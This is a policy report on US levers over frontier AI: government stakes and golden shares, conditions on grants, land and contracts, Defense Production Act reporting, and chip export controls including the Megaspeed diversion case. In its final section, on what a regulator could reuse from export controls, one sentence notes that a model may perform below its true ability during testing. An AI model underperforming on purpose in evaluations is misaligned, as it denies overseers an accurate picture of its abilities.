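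### Which shares bring oversight

Felix Wu asks which forms of ownership spread the gains from AI more widely and which strengthen public oversight. The existing deals and proposals differ a great deal on both.

| Arrangement | Government's financial interest | Its influence over decisions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | 9.9 percent | No board seat; generally votes with the board | In force |
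| U.S. Steel golden share | None | One director; veto over some decisions | In force |
| Altman's proposal | 5 percent of each leading AI company | Unclear | Under discussion |
| Sanders's bill | 50 percent of each large AI company | Half the votes, and seats on the board | In committee |

The Intel terms are the worst combination for safety. Universal Asset Owners' *When the State Joins the Cap Table* notes that the government also has no special right to information about the company. If it held a stake in a frontier developer on the same terms, it would lose money whenever a rule slowed the company, but would not learn about an alarming test result or be able to act on it. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests, as one option, small non-voting stakes in AI companies that benefit from public support. These might make the industry more popular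 but would have the same defect.

A golden share, by contrast, is a special share that lets a government decide certain matters, however small its investment. President Trump obtained the first one in federal history in 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026), a *Harvard Law Review* article that defends it as lawful. The government can veto plant closures and cuts to an $11 billion investment plan, and it appoints one independent director, but the article describes the share as "noneconomic". A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model, and the Treasury would lose no money if the share price fell.

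A government might not use such a veto to make AI safer. Wilkins and Tucker report that the Trump administration made U.S. Steel reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois, within months of gaining partial control. The administration has so far used its influence to keep production up, and it could do the same with an AI company, for instance by vetoing a decision to pause training. A golden share would increase state control over AI, but it would not be a binding safety rule unless its terms specified in advance what the company had to do to prevent severe harm.

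A seat on the board would at least give a government more information, because its director could ask to see the company's own test results, while outside testers need the developer's permission. But under ordinary company law directors must serve the company and keep its secrets, so the government's director could not simply pass the results on to a regulator.

A single director can also lose every vote. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed its shares in November 2026, and that an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. A government with 5 percent could not outvote the founders or the trust. Even control of the board may not be enough. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but employees and investors rebelled. He returned four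 days later, and most of the directors who had removed him then left.

### The argument over public ownership

Opponents of ownership mostly worry about competition. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer separates "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns companies outright, from "soft" forms such as minority stakes and profit-sharing. He rejects both because officials would end up choosing which companies deserve support and which technical approaches developers pursue. R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* goes further, saying that state ownership "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline" in technology companies. That claim is too sweeping, since France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus, which has overtaken Boeing in deliveries.

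Klaassen objects that past bailouts rescued failing companies, whereas the new stakes are bids for control without an exit strategy. The lack of an exit strategy also matters for regulation, because the conflict of interest lasts as long as the government keeps its shares. The government finished selling its General Motors shares after four and a half years but has announced no plan to sell its Intel shares.

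Critics on the left also see a danger of capture. The LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* describes the Intel deal as "corporate capture" that protects an established company and weakens the state's ability to direct economic development.

Wilkins and Tucker of the progressive Roosevelt Institute defend public ownership as a form of democratic control. Voters have no say in who sits on OpenAI's board, but a government with shares can vote on company policy and may appoint directors. Shares are also quick to acquire. By contrast, one of the Biden administration's climate funds took two years to award its grants, and the recipients still did not have the money when Trump returned to office and ended the programme.

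They concede that a government might never oppose the company's managers, or might use its shares to enrich the president's family, and that business could capture officials even more than it already has. As a remedy, they propose congressional oversight of how the government votes its shares, along with campaign finance reform.

Their main example is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which has used its shares to limit executives' pay and promote the hiring of women. But the fund invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government rarely regulates the companies it partly owns. None of their examples involves an owner that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous product. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, even Norway, whose fund many regard as the best governed in the world, has political disputes over how to use its ownership rights.

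Sanders's bill deals with several of these problems. An independent seven-member commission would vote the shares, and the president could remove a member only for misconduct or neglect. The commission's directors could put public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Each company would issue new shares, cutting the Anthropic founders' portion of the votes from 50.1 percent to about 25 percent. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder resolution that needed a majority but could not pass one alone.

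But the bill also gives voters a financial reason to dislike safety rules. It would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, and *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that this could pay more than $1,000 a person. If a rule lowered the fund's value by 10 percent, a family of four would lose about $400 a year. The payments would total about $350 billion a year, but Wilkins and Tucker expect the shares to earn only tens of billions in dividends. Under the bill, the payments cannot require the fund to sell its shares, so either the payments would be much smaller than Sanders estimates, or the commission would have to press the companies to pay far more in dividends, which could leave them less to spend on safety.

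The bill also forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This sensibly protects consumers, but it could prevent the commission from slowing a dangerous race. If the commission made one developer delay a risky model, the others could go ahead, and if it voted for the same delay at all of them, it might break the law. A rule that bound every developer would avoid this problem, and even Thierer prefers generally applicable regulation to public ownership.

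## Can public money and emergency powers carry binding safety conditions?

When a government offers a company a grant, a building site or a contract, it can attach duties that no general law imposes, even if it owns no shares in the company. Economists call this conditionality. The United States has attached conditions to money for chip factories, to federal land for data centres and to government purchases of AI. From 2023 to 2025 it also used a Korean War law to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Several of these duties dealt directly with dangerous AI, but President Trump had revoked the most important ones by July 2025.

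### What counts as a condition

*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) defines conditionality narrowly. A subsidy is conditional only if companies must also do something they might otherwise avoid because of the cost, such as training workers or cutting emissions. If a government subsidises exports and companies export more, the subsidy has worked, but that doesn't make it conditional.

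Mazzucato and Rodrik's typology classifies conditions partly by the behaviour the government wants: making products affordable, directing work towards a social goal, sharing profits with the public or reinvesting them. It also classifies them by whether every company gets the same terms or negotiates its own, how the government and the company share losses and gains, and how the government checks compliance. Mazzucato and Rodrik illustrate these differences with case studies but don't try to measure whether the conditions worked.

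A duty to test AI models for dangerous abilities would direct a company's work towards a social goal, but checking compliance would probably be the hardest part. In the 1960s South Korea and Taiwan made cheap credit and tax breaks depend on export targets, which a government can check by counting exports at the port. A safety condition has no such measure of success, so it has to specify actions, such as running a test, and officials have to judge whether the company did them properly. Mazzucato and Rodrik argue that this requires officials with enough independence to discipline companies and enough contact with them to understand their decisions. NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* warns that the successful historical cases all come from East Asia in the 1980s and 1990s, and that people underestimate how much the choice of suitable conditions depends on technological uncertainty.

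A company will also refuse a condition that costs it more than the support is worth. Grants under the CHIPS and Science Act were meant to cover 5 to 15 percent of the cost of building a chip factory, so a company planning a $20 billion factory could expect $1 billion to $3 billion. It would give up the grant rather than accept a condition that cost it $4 billion.

### Chip factories and China

The best-known CHIPS Act conditions are about China. According to Fierce Sensors' *US Commerce issues final national security guardrails on CHIPS incentives*, companies that accept the funding may not materially expand chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The law also limits joint research and technology licensing with those countries. *Frequently Asked Questions* from NIST, the federal standards agency, calls the two rules the Expansion Clawback and the Technology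 Clawback, because the Commerce Department can reclaim the grant from a company that breaks them. Commerce first proposed applying the rules to every company under the same ownership as the recipient, but the final version covered fewer affiliates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2023).

Commerce added its own conditions. Applicants had to explain how they would find and train workers, and companies with large projects had to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. None of these conditions, which applied to chipmakers, dealt with the safety of AI models.

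### The Defense Production Act duty

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence and demand information from it. President Biden used the power to demand information in his October 2023 executive order on AI. A developer had to report whether or not it took anything from the government, so the requirement was not strictly a condition of public support.

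The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model weights from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The main threshold was about five times the estimated number of operations used to train GPT-4, the leading model of the time, so at first the duty applied mostly to models that companies were still planning.

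Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. At the 40 percent of full speed that training runs might achieve, it would take about a month. The cluster rule therefore let the government identify who could train a reportable model, even if they had not yet started.

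In January 2024, AI companies were about to start reporting safety test results to the government under the Defense Production Act (Boak, 2024). In September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. The reporting requirement only gave officials information. If a company reported that its model could help someone make a pathogen, the executive order behind the requirement gave the government no power to stop the model's release.

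President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, according to Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration*. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

### Data centres on federal land

Biden issued his most detailed safety conditions six days before he left office, in *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the defence and energy departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, and lease them for frontier AI data centres.

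Companies that owned or operated these data centres would have had to sign an agreement letting the American AI Safety Institute help evaluate models for national-security and other significant risks. The agreement would have covered any model developed, stored or run at the site, so a company could not have avoided it by training the model elsewhere. Leaseholders would also have had to follow security standards for model weights, disclose their investors and take part in regular assessments of their models' implications for national security.

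Other terms had different aims. Leaseholders had to obtain enough new clean power for the site, plan to offer spare computing power to small companies, and buy American-made chips or prepare to use them. Labour standards were among the criteria for choosing leaseholders.

Like the reporting duty, the safety terms would not have obliged a company to hold back a model after a bad test result. The order also offered companies little in return. Companies had to pay market rent and every other cost, so the main attractions were the site itself and help with permits. A developer that could find private land with a power connection had little reason to accept the conditions.

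Trump replaced the order in July 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order dropped the safety terms and promised more support for large data centres through loans, grants and tax incentives. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) dismissed the earlier terms as "pages of DEI and climate requirements" and did not mention model evaluations or the security of weights.

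The federal government is still leasing its land for AI data centres. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the investment firm Brookfield to build a $100 billion data centre at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) promoted the project as a source of 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. That month the government also chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Neither company develops frontier models, so a safety condition in its lease would have to extend to the AI developers that rent the computers.

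### Government purchases of AI

Federal contracts now contain some safety terms. A standard AI clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government may test the model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and can suspend its use at any time. Contractors must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

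But the clause is mainly about protecting government data. It applies only to language models the government is buying, so the same developer could sell a less safe model to everyone else. It also lets a contractor weaken the guardrails as long as it gives notice.

Much of the argument over the drafts was about political neutrality. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies not to buy models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and GSA's first draft, published in March 2026, required contractors to follow "unbiased AI principles". The final clause mostly drops that phrase. It instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, although the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content".

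| Instrument | Duties on AI safety and security | Other duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | None | Limits on expansion in China; workforce plans; profit-sharing | China limits in force |
| Defense Production Act reporting | Report training runs, test results and protection of weights | Report large computing clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| Federal land order | Allow model evaluations; secure the weights; disclose investors | Clean power; American chips; access for small companies | Revoked July 2025 |
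| GSA clause | Give notice of weaker guardrails; allow government tests | Data protection; objective answers; limits on foreign control | In force |

### When the government insists and when it gives way

The government's harshest known response to an AI company over contract terms came in a dispute about how it could use a model, not about making the model safer. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the government then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had never agreed to the new term, so the government was not enforcing a signed contract. The order still shows that the government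 will give up a product it uses in order to impose a condition it cares about.

GSA's first draft would have extended a similar demand to civilian contracts. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the draft would override suppliers' own safety policies by giving the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". After companies objected, GSA limited the licence to the work described in each contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints in August, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). GSA made further concessions before the final version. The negotiation removed a term that could have made AI use less safe, so weaker conditions aren't always worse for safety.

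The clearest waiver came in August 2025, when the government turned Intel's grants into shares and dropped the project milestones and profit-sharing terms attached to them. Intel was behind schedule and short of money, and reclaiming the grants would have made it harder to build the factories the government wanted. The limits on expansion in China survived. Congress had written them into the CHIPS Act, whereas the Commerce Department had set the profit-sharing terms and could drop them. The limits also suited the Trump administration's aims, so the law may not have been the only reason they lasted.

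### How a condition compares with a statute

Unlike a statute, which can cover every developer above a certain size, a condition covers only those that want what the government is offering, and frontier developers can often do without it. The Paducah data centre alone will cost more than twice the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act provided for grants, and private investors are paying for it. Government contracts probably give officials more influence than grants do, because some bring prestige and military work as well as revenue. The Defense Production Act bound developers directly, whether or not they wanted government support.

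Conditions are also easier to undo than statutes. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and GSA can withdraw its clause without asking Congress. A signed contract can outlast the order behind it, but the government can agree to release the company, as it did with Intel. Repealing a federal statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. Congress can also write a condition into law, as it did with the China limits. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a similar bill, which would direct the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

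The penalty for breaking a condition is usually the loss of the benefit. Under the GSA clause, a contractor dismissed for cause may also have to pay the cost of removing its model, up to 25 percent of the value of the order. A contractor that lies about its compliance risks more, because the government can recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act. Ignoring a duty under the Defense Production Act carries a criminal penalty of a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and only the prison term would worry an executive at a frontier developer. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for such companies too, but the fines apply whether or not a developer sells anything to the government. In November 2026, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce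 the law, according to Crowell & Moring.

Companies can challenge both conditions on public money and rules made under emergency powers in court. Anthropic sued over its exclusion from federal work. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require AIDS charities to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding, because the requirement extended beyond the funded work. A developer might use that precedent against a contract term that controlled what it said about models it sold to other customers. Developers could also have argued that the Defense Production Act was never meant for safety reporting, but Trump revoked the order requiring the reports before a court ruled on this.

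If the government decides not to enforce a contract, people who aren't party to it can rarely force the government to, though an employee who knows of fraud can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. But when a statute orders an agency to write a safety rule by a certain date, people harmed by a delay can often ask a court to compel the agency to write it. They would have much more trouble challenging the Trump administration's framework for reviewing models before release, which was still unpublished in mid-October 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this framework de facto licensing.

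## Do export controls build the machinery that safety rules would need?

Export controls, the legal limits on selling or transferring goods and technology abroad, are the closest thing the United States has to a frontier AI licensing system backed by statute. The government can refuse to let a company sell an AI chip abroad, and people who ignore the refusal can go to prison. No federal law gives it comparable power over the release of an AI model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, calls export controls the "toothier part" of American frontier AI regulation. A safety regulator could copy their customer checks, independent testing and penalties. But they control where chips go, so they don't restrict American companies from training the most capable models at home.

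### From threshold to penalty

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the department, writes the list and issues the licences.

Whether an AI chip needs an export licence depends mainly on its speed. BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The same chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about the same whichever speed the maker quotes. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell China any data-centre AI chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some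 slower ones.

BIS announces in advance how it will treat license applications. An exporter can expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, while officials weigh each sale under case-by-case review. Exporters must also find out who will use the chips and watch for "red flags" such as a buyer whose business has no obvious need for them.

Officials can put a buyer they distrust on the Entity List. American companies then need a licence to sell it goods, software or technology, and BIS usually refuses. Officials can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single exporter that it needs a licence for that customer.

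A deliberate violation of export controls carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the sale, without proving intent. If a company illegally sold 29,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, that penalty could reach $1.7 billion. New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty for a repeat violation at $3 million. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that export penalties are rising and that Congress may raise the maximum further.

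### Counting the chips in a training run

Chips are a useful handle for regulators because training a frontier model takes so many of them. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting order. Its chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it keeps them busy 40 percent of the time:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

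To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $870 million, not including buildings or power. Few companies can afford that, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading chips. A regulator can count chips and inspect the buildings that house them. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them onto a memory stick.

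A speed limit on each chip raises the cost of the training run but doesn't make it impossible. The developer would need about 96,000 chips that score just under 4,800, instead of 29,000 faster ones, along with more power and a more complicated network.

Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower that cost further. Suppose, for example, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year and the price of computation halves every two years.

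| To match the original model | At the start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Original chips needed for 100 days | 29,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Cost of chips | $870 million | $110 million | $14 million |

After four years, a developer could match the original model for the price of a small office building. The new model would fall below both a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A fixed threshold would still cover the largest new models, which are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before, but it would miss cheaper versions of older dangerous models. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to supervise many more companies, most of them small.

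Another weakness, which Caputo identifies, is that a threshold based on training may not count the computation a model does while it answers a question. Developers also improve results by increasing this computation. His point about thresholds holds even though gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, haven't run out, as he thought they might.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

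The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the aim was to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, including its use of AI to design weapons. The agency was much more worried about who would have advanced AI than about whether the technology was safe.

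The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making versions for China with slower connections, which needed no licence. In October 2023 BIS removed the connection-speed criterion and extended the controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated.

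BIS put the 2022 rule into force without first holding the usual public consultation. When companies complained, it replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The 2018 Act allows this speed, which would also help a safety regulator that had just learned of a dangerous AI capability, though an administration can loosen the rules just as fast.

The Biden administration's last major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, came closest to regulating models themselves. Issued in January 2025, it extended chip controls to most of the world and added a control on model weights. As Caputo describes it, close allies could import chips freely, most other countries were limited to 50,000 advanced chips unless the buyers met demanding security requirements, and China and other adversaries could import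 effectively none.

The weights control applied to closed models, whose weights are kept private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to a data centre in China, and could expect a refusal. But the rule exempted weights published for anyone to download, including in China. It was meant to keep an American advantage out of foreign hands, and weights that anyone could download no longer provided one. Someone worried about terrorists using a model to build a weapon would consider publication worse than sending the weights to a Chinese data centre.

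The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class customers. The United States lost its only federal control aimed specifically at frontier model weights before the rule had any practical effect.

### Licences in return for revenue

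In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales to China of two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 if the government received 25 percent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the H200 policy into its rules the following month. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold.

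The rule caps sales of a chip to China at half the number the company has shipped to American customers. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

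TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but the testing requirement brings them through the United States, where Trump put a 25 percent import tariff on such chips in January 2026. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids charging for a licence application. An import tariff avoids both prohibitions, at least formally.

BIS then approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that exporters had asked to send 3.4 million. If all the approved chips were as fast as the one in the example above, they would be enough for 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. But the records mark them "Approved, not shipped",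 as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out, and it is unclear how many reached China.

At $30,000 a chip, a 25 percent share of those sales would come to about $6.6 billion. The administration justified the new policy on security grounds, and its supporters argue that Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia will spend less on chips from Huawei, its main Chinese rival. If they're right, that is a reason to allow the sales, but it doesn't justify charging for them. If a sale would strengthen the Chinese military, a payment to the US Treasury wouldn't undo the harm.

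A charge on chip sales could work like a corrective tax, discouraging sales in proportion to the danger. But the administration has not presented its 25 percent charge as an estimate of danger. It raised the percentage when it allowed a more powerful chip, and it did not explain how it had arrived at either figure. If a safety regulator worked this way, the developer with the most dangerous model might still be able to release it by paying the most.

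### Rented chips and the defence bill

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence to give it access, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

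BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. For chips rated at 16,000 TPP each, the limit is 750 chips. That many chips running for 100 days would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The limit is low enough to prevent most frontier training, but 750 chips can still run an existing model for many users.

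The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule. It also added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to the places for which exporters need a licence, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The administration had rejected Biden's global chip controls as too burdensome, but eighteen months later it brought back part of them.

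Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Neither chamber had voted on the final bill by 4 December. If it passes, the president will no longer be able to trade those chips for revenue or diplomatic concessions during the ban.

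### Megaspeed

Export controls work only as well as the government can track the chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's larger customers. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

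BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but "commerce has the pen". *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips in the meantime. A listing in the summer of 2025 might not have stopped every shipment, but it would have warned every American supplier, not just the one under investigation.

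The case became a scandal in November, when the public learned that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. He denies giving her confidential information. Two House committees interviewed him in private for 11 hours on 1 December. He had previously denied that any Nvidia chips had been diverted, but now accepted that some had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat present. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, adds that Jensen Huang could not tell the committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made.

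Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. The next day the committees questioned its top lawyer, Tim Teter. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Meeks concluded the company "had no real person in charge" of complying with export controls, and that the Republican chair, Brian Mast, compared its controls to those of a video-game chipmaker. Nvidia had announced a larger compliance programme the day before the interviews with its executives began. The Justice Department has not accused the company of wrongdoing.

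This is discouraging for anyone who wants to regulate frontier developers through their own internal checks. Nvidia faced criminal penalties, knew the US government cared intensely about its chips and had ample money for compliance staff, yet if the committees are right, it gave nobody clear responsibility. The government had grounds for suspicion but was slow to use its strongest tool.

BIS is also small for the job. In March 2025 the White House froze $20 million of BIS's funds, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Democratic senators put that at 10.5 percent of the agency's budget, which implies a total of about $190 million. The agency then had roughly 500 to 600 staff, who also handled controls on other goods, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. Megaspeed's reported imports after Nvidia cut it off were worth about four times the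 agency's annual budget.

A bipartisan bill to strengthen BIS would create technical advisory committees to help with licensing (*Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, Bennet, 2026). The agency has moved towards enforcement and talks less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026). Enforcement may deter smugglers, but a regulator of fast-changing technology also needs engineers at the companies to explain what is about to change.

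### Tracking chips after the sale

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers have been negotiating as part of the defence bill, would make export controls rely less on sellers' promises. A version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce a year to require a way of detecting when exported chips are diverted. Commerce could choose a technical feature in the chip or inspections at the buyer's site.

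One technical way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow the area. The chip also needs a secret key that is hard to extract, or a smuggler could have another device answer for it.

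Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, which would let a dishonest buyer prepare for them. Rehman contrasts this with nuclear inspections, some of which come at short notice. The criticism seems fair, though Commerce could still choose to make the visits unpredictable. The larger limitation for AI safety is that the bill covers only exported chips, so the government would learn nothing from it about clusters inside the United States.

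### The effect on rivalry with China

Controls that slow China's developers may also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. In July 2026, Beijing called the defence-bill measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained hidden tracking or shut-off features, which Nvidia denied. Location checks could one day help two governments verify an agreement to limit training, but China is unlikely to trust a system that the United States designed to enforce its own embargo.

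CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the controls led China to redouble its subsidies for chipmaking, which could eventually produce technology that overtakes America's. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* emphasises the damage to China's chip industry, above all from the Dutch refusal to sell it the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Both effects are plausible, though a shortage of machines hurts at once and subsidies take years to produce results. China had been subsidising chips heavily since at least 2014, so the controls can't explain all of its spending.

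The main safety benefit of the controls may be time. In November 2026, a group of senators cited estimates that China's frontier AI was six to nine months behind America's. If that gap is real and the controls helped create it, American developers could use some of that time for testing without losing the lead. But the controls don't require them to, and Chinese developers can close part of the gap without Nvidia chips, for instance by training on the outputs of American models.

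### What a safety regulator could take over

The customer checks would be the easiest part of export controls to reuse for safety rules. Enforcing the November rule depends on data centres knowing who rents large amounts of computing power and who owns those customers. A safety regulator would need the same information to identify who is training a frontier model, and could require it of American data centres too. Biden's reporting order called for something similar before Trump revoked it.

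The rules for testing laboratories are also a useful precedent. BIS does not accept the exporter's own measurements of an H200 and requires a laboratory that is independent of the manufacturer and has no financial interest in the sale. Congress could apply the same standard to companies that test models for dangerous abilities. But measuring a chip's speed is far simpler than judging a model's behaviour. A chip's specifications stay the same from test to test, while a model may perform below its true ability during a test or show an ability only when a user phrases a request in an unusual way. Commerce's model testers also work in CAISI, a separate body from BIS, which employs licensing officers and criminal investigators.

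The licensing power would need a new statute. The 2018 Act covers exports, so it doesn't cover a model that an American company trains in Virginia and sells only to Americans. Foreign customers don't necessarily change this. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export as long as they can't download it. The November rule narrows that position without abandoning it.

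Even a broader export law would miss some of the risks that worry safety researchers most, because they can arise before a company sells anything. A developer that already has its chips can train a model, use it internally for months, and give it access to the company's code and research, all without needing a licence from BIS.

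## Does treating AI as a security matter produce rules or discretion?

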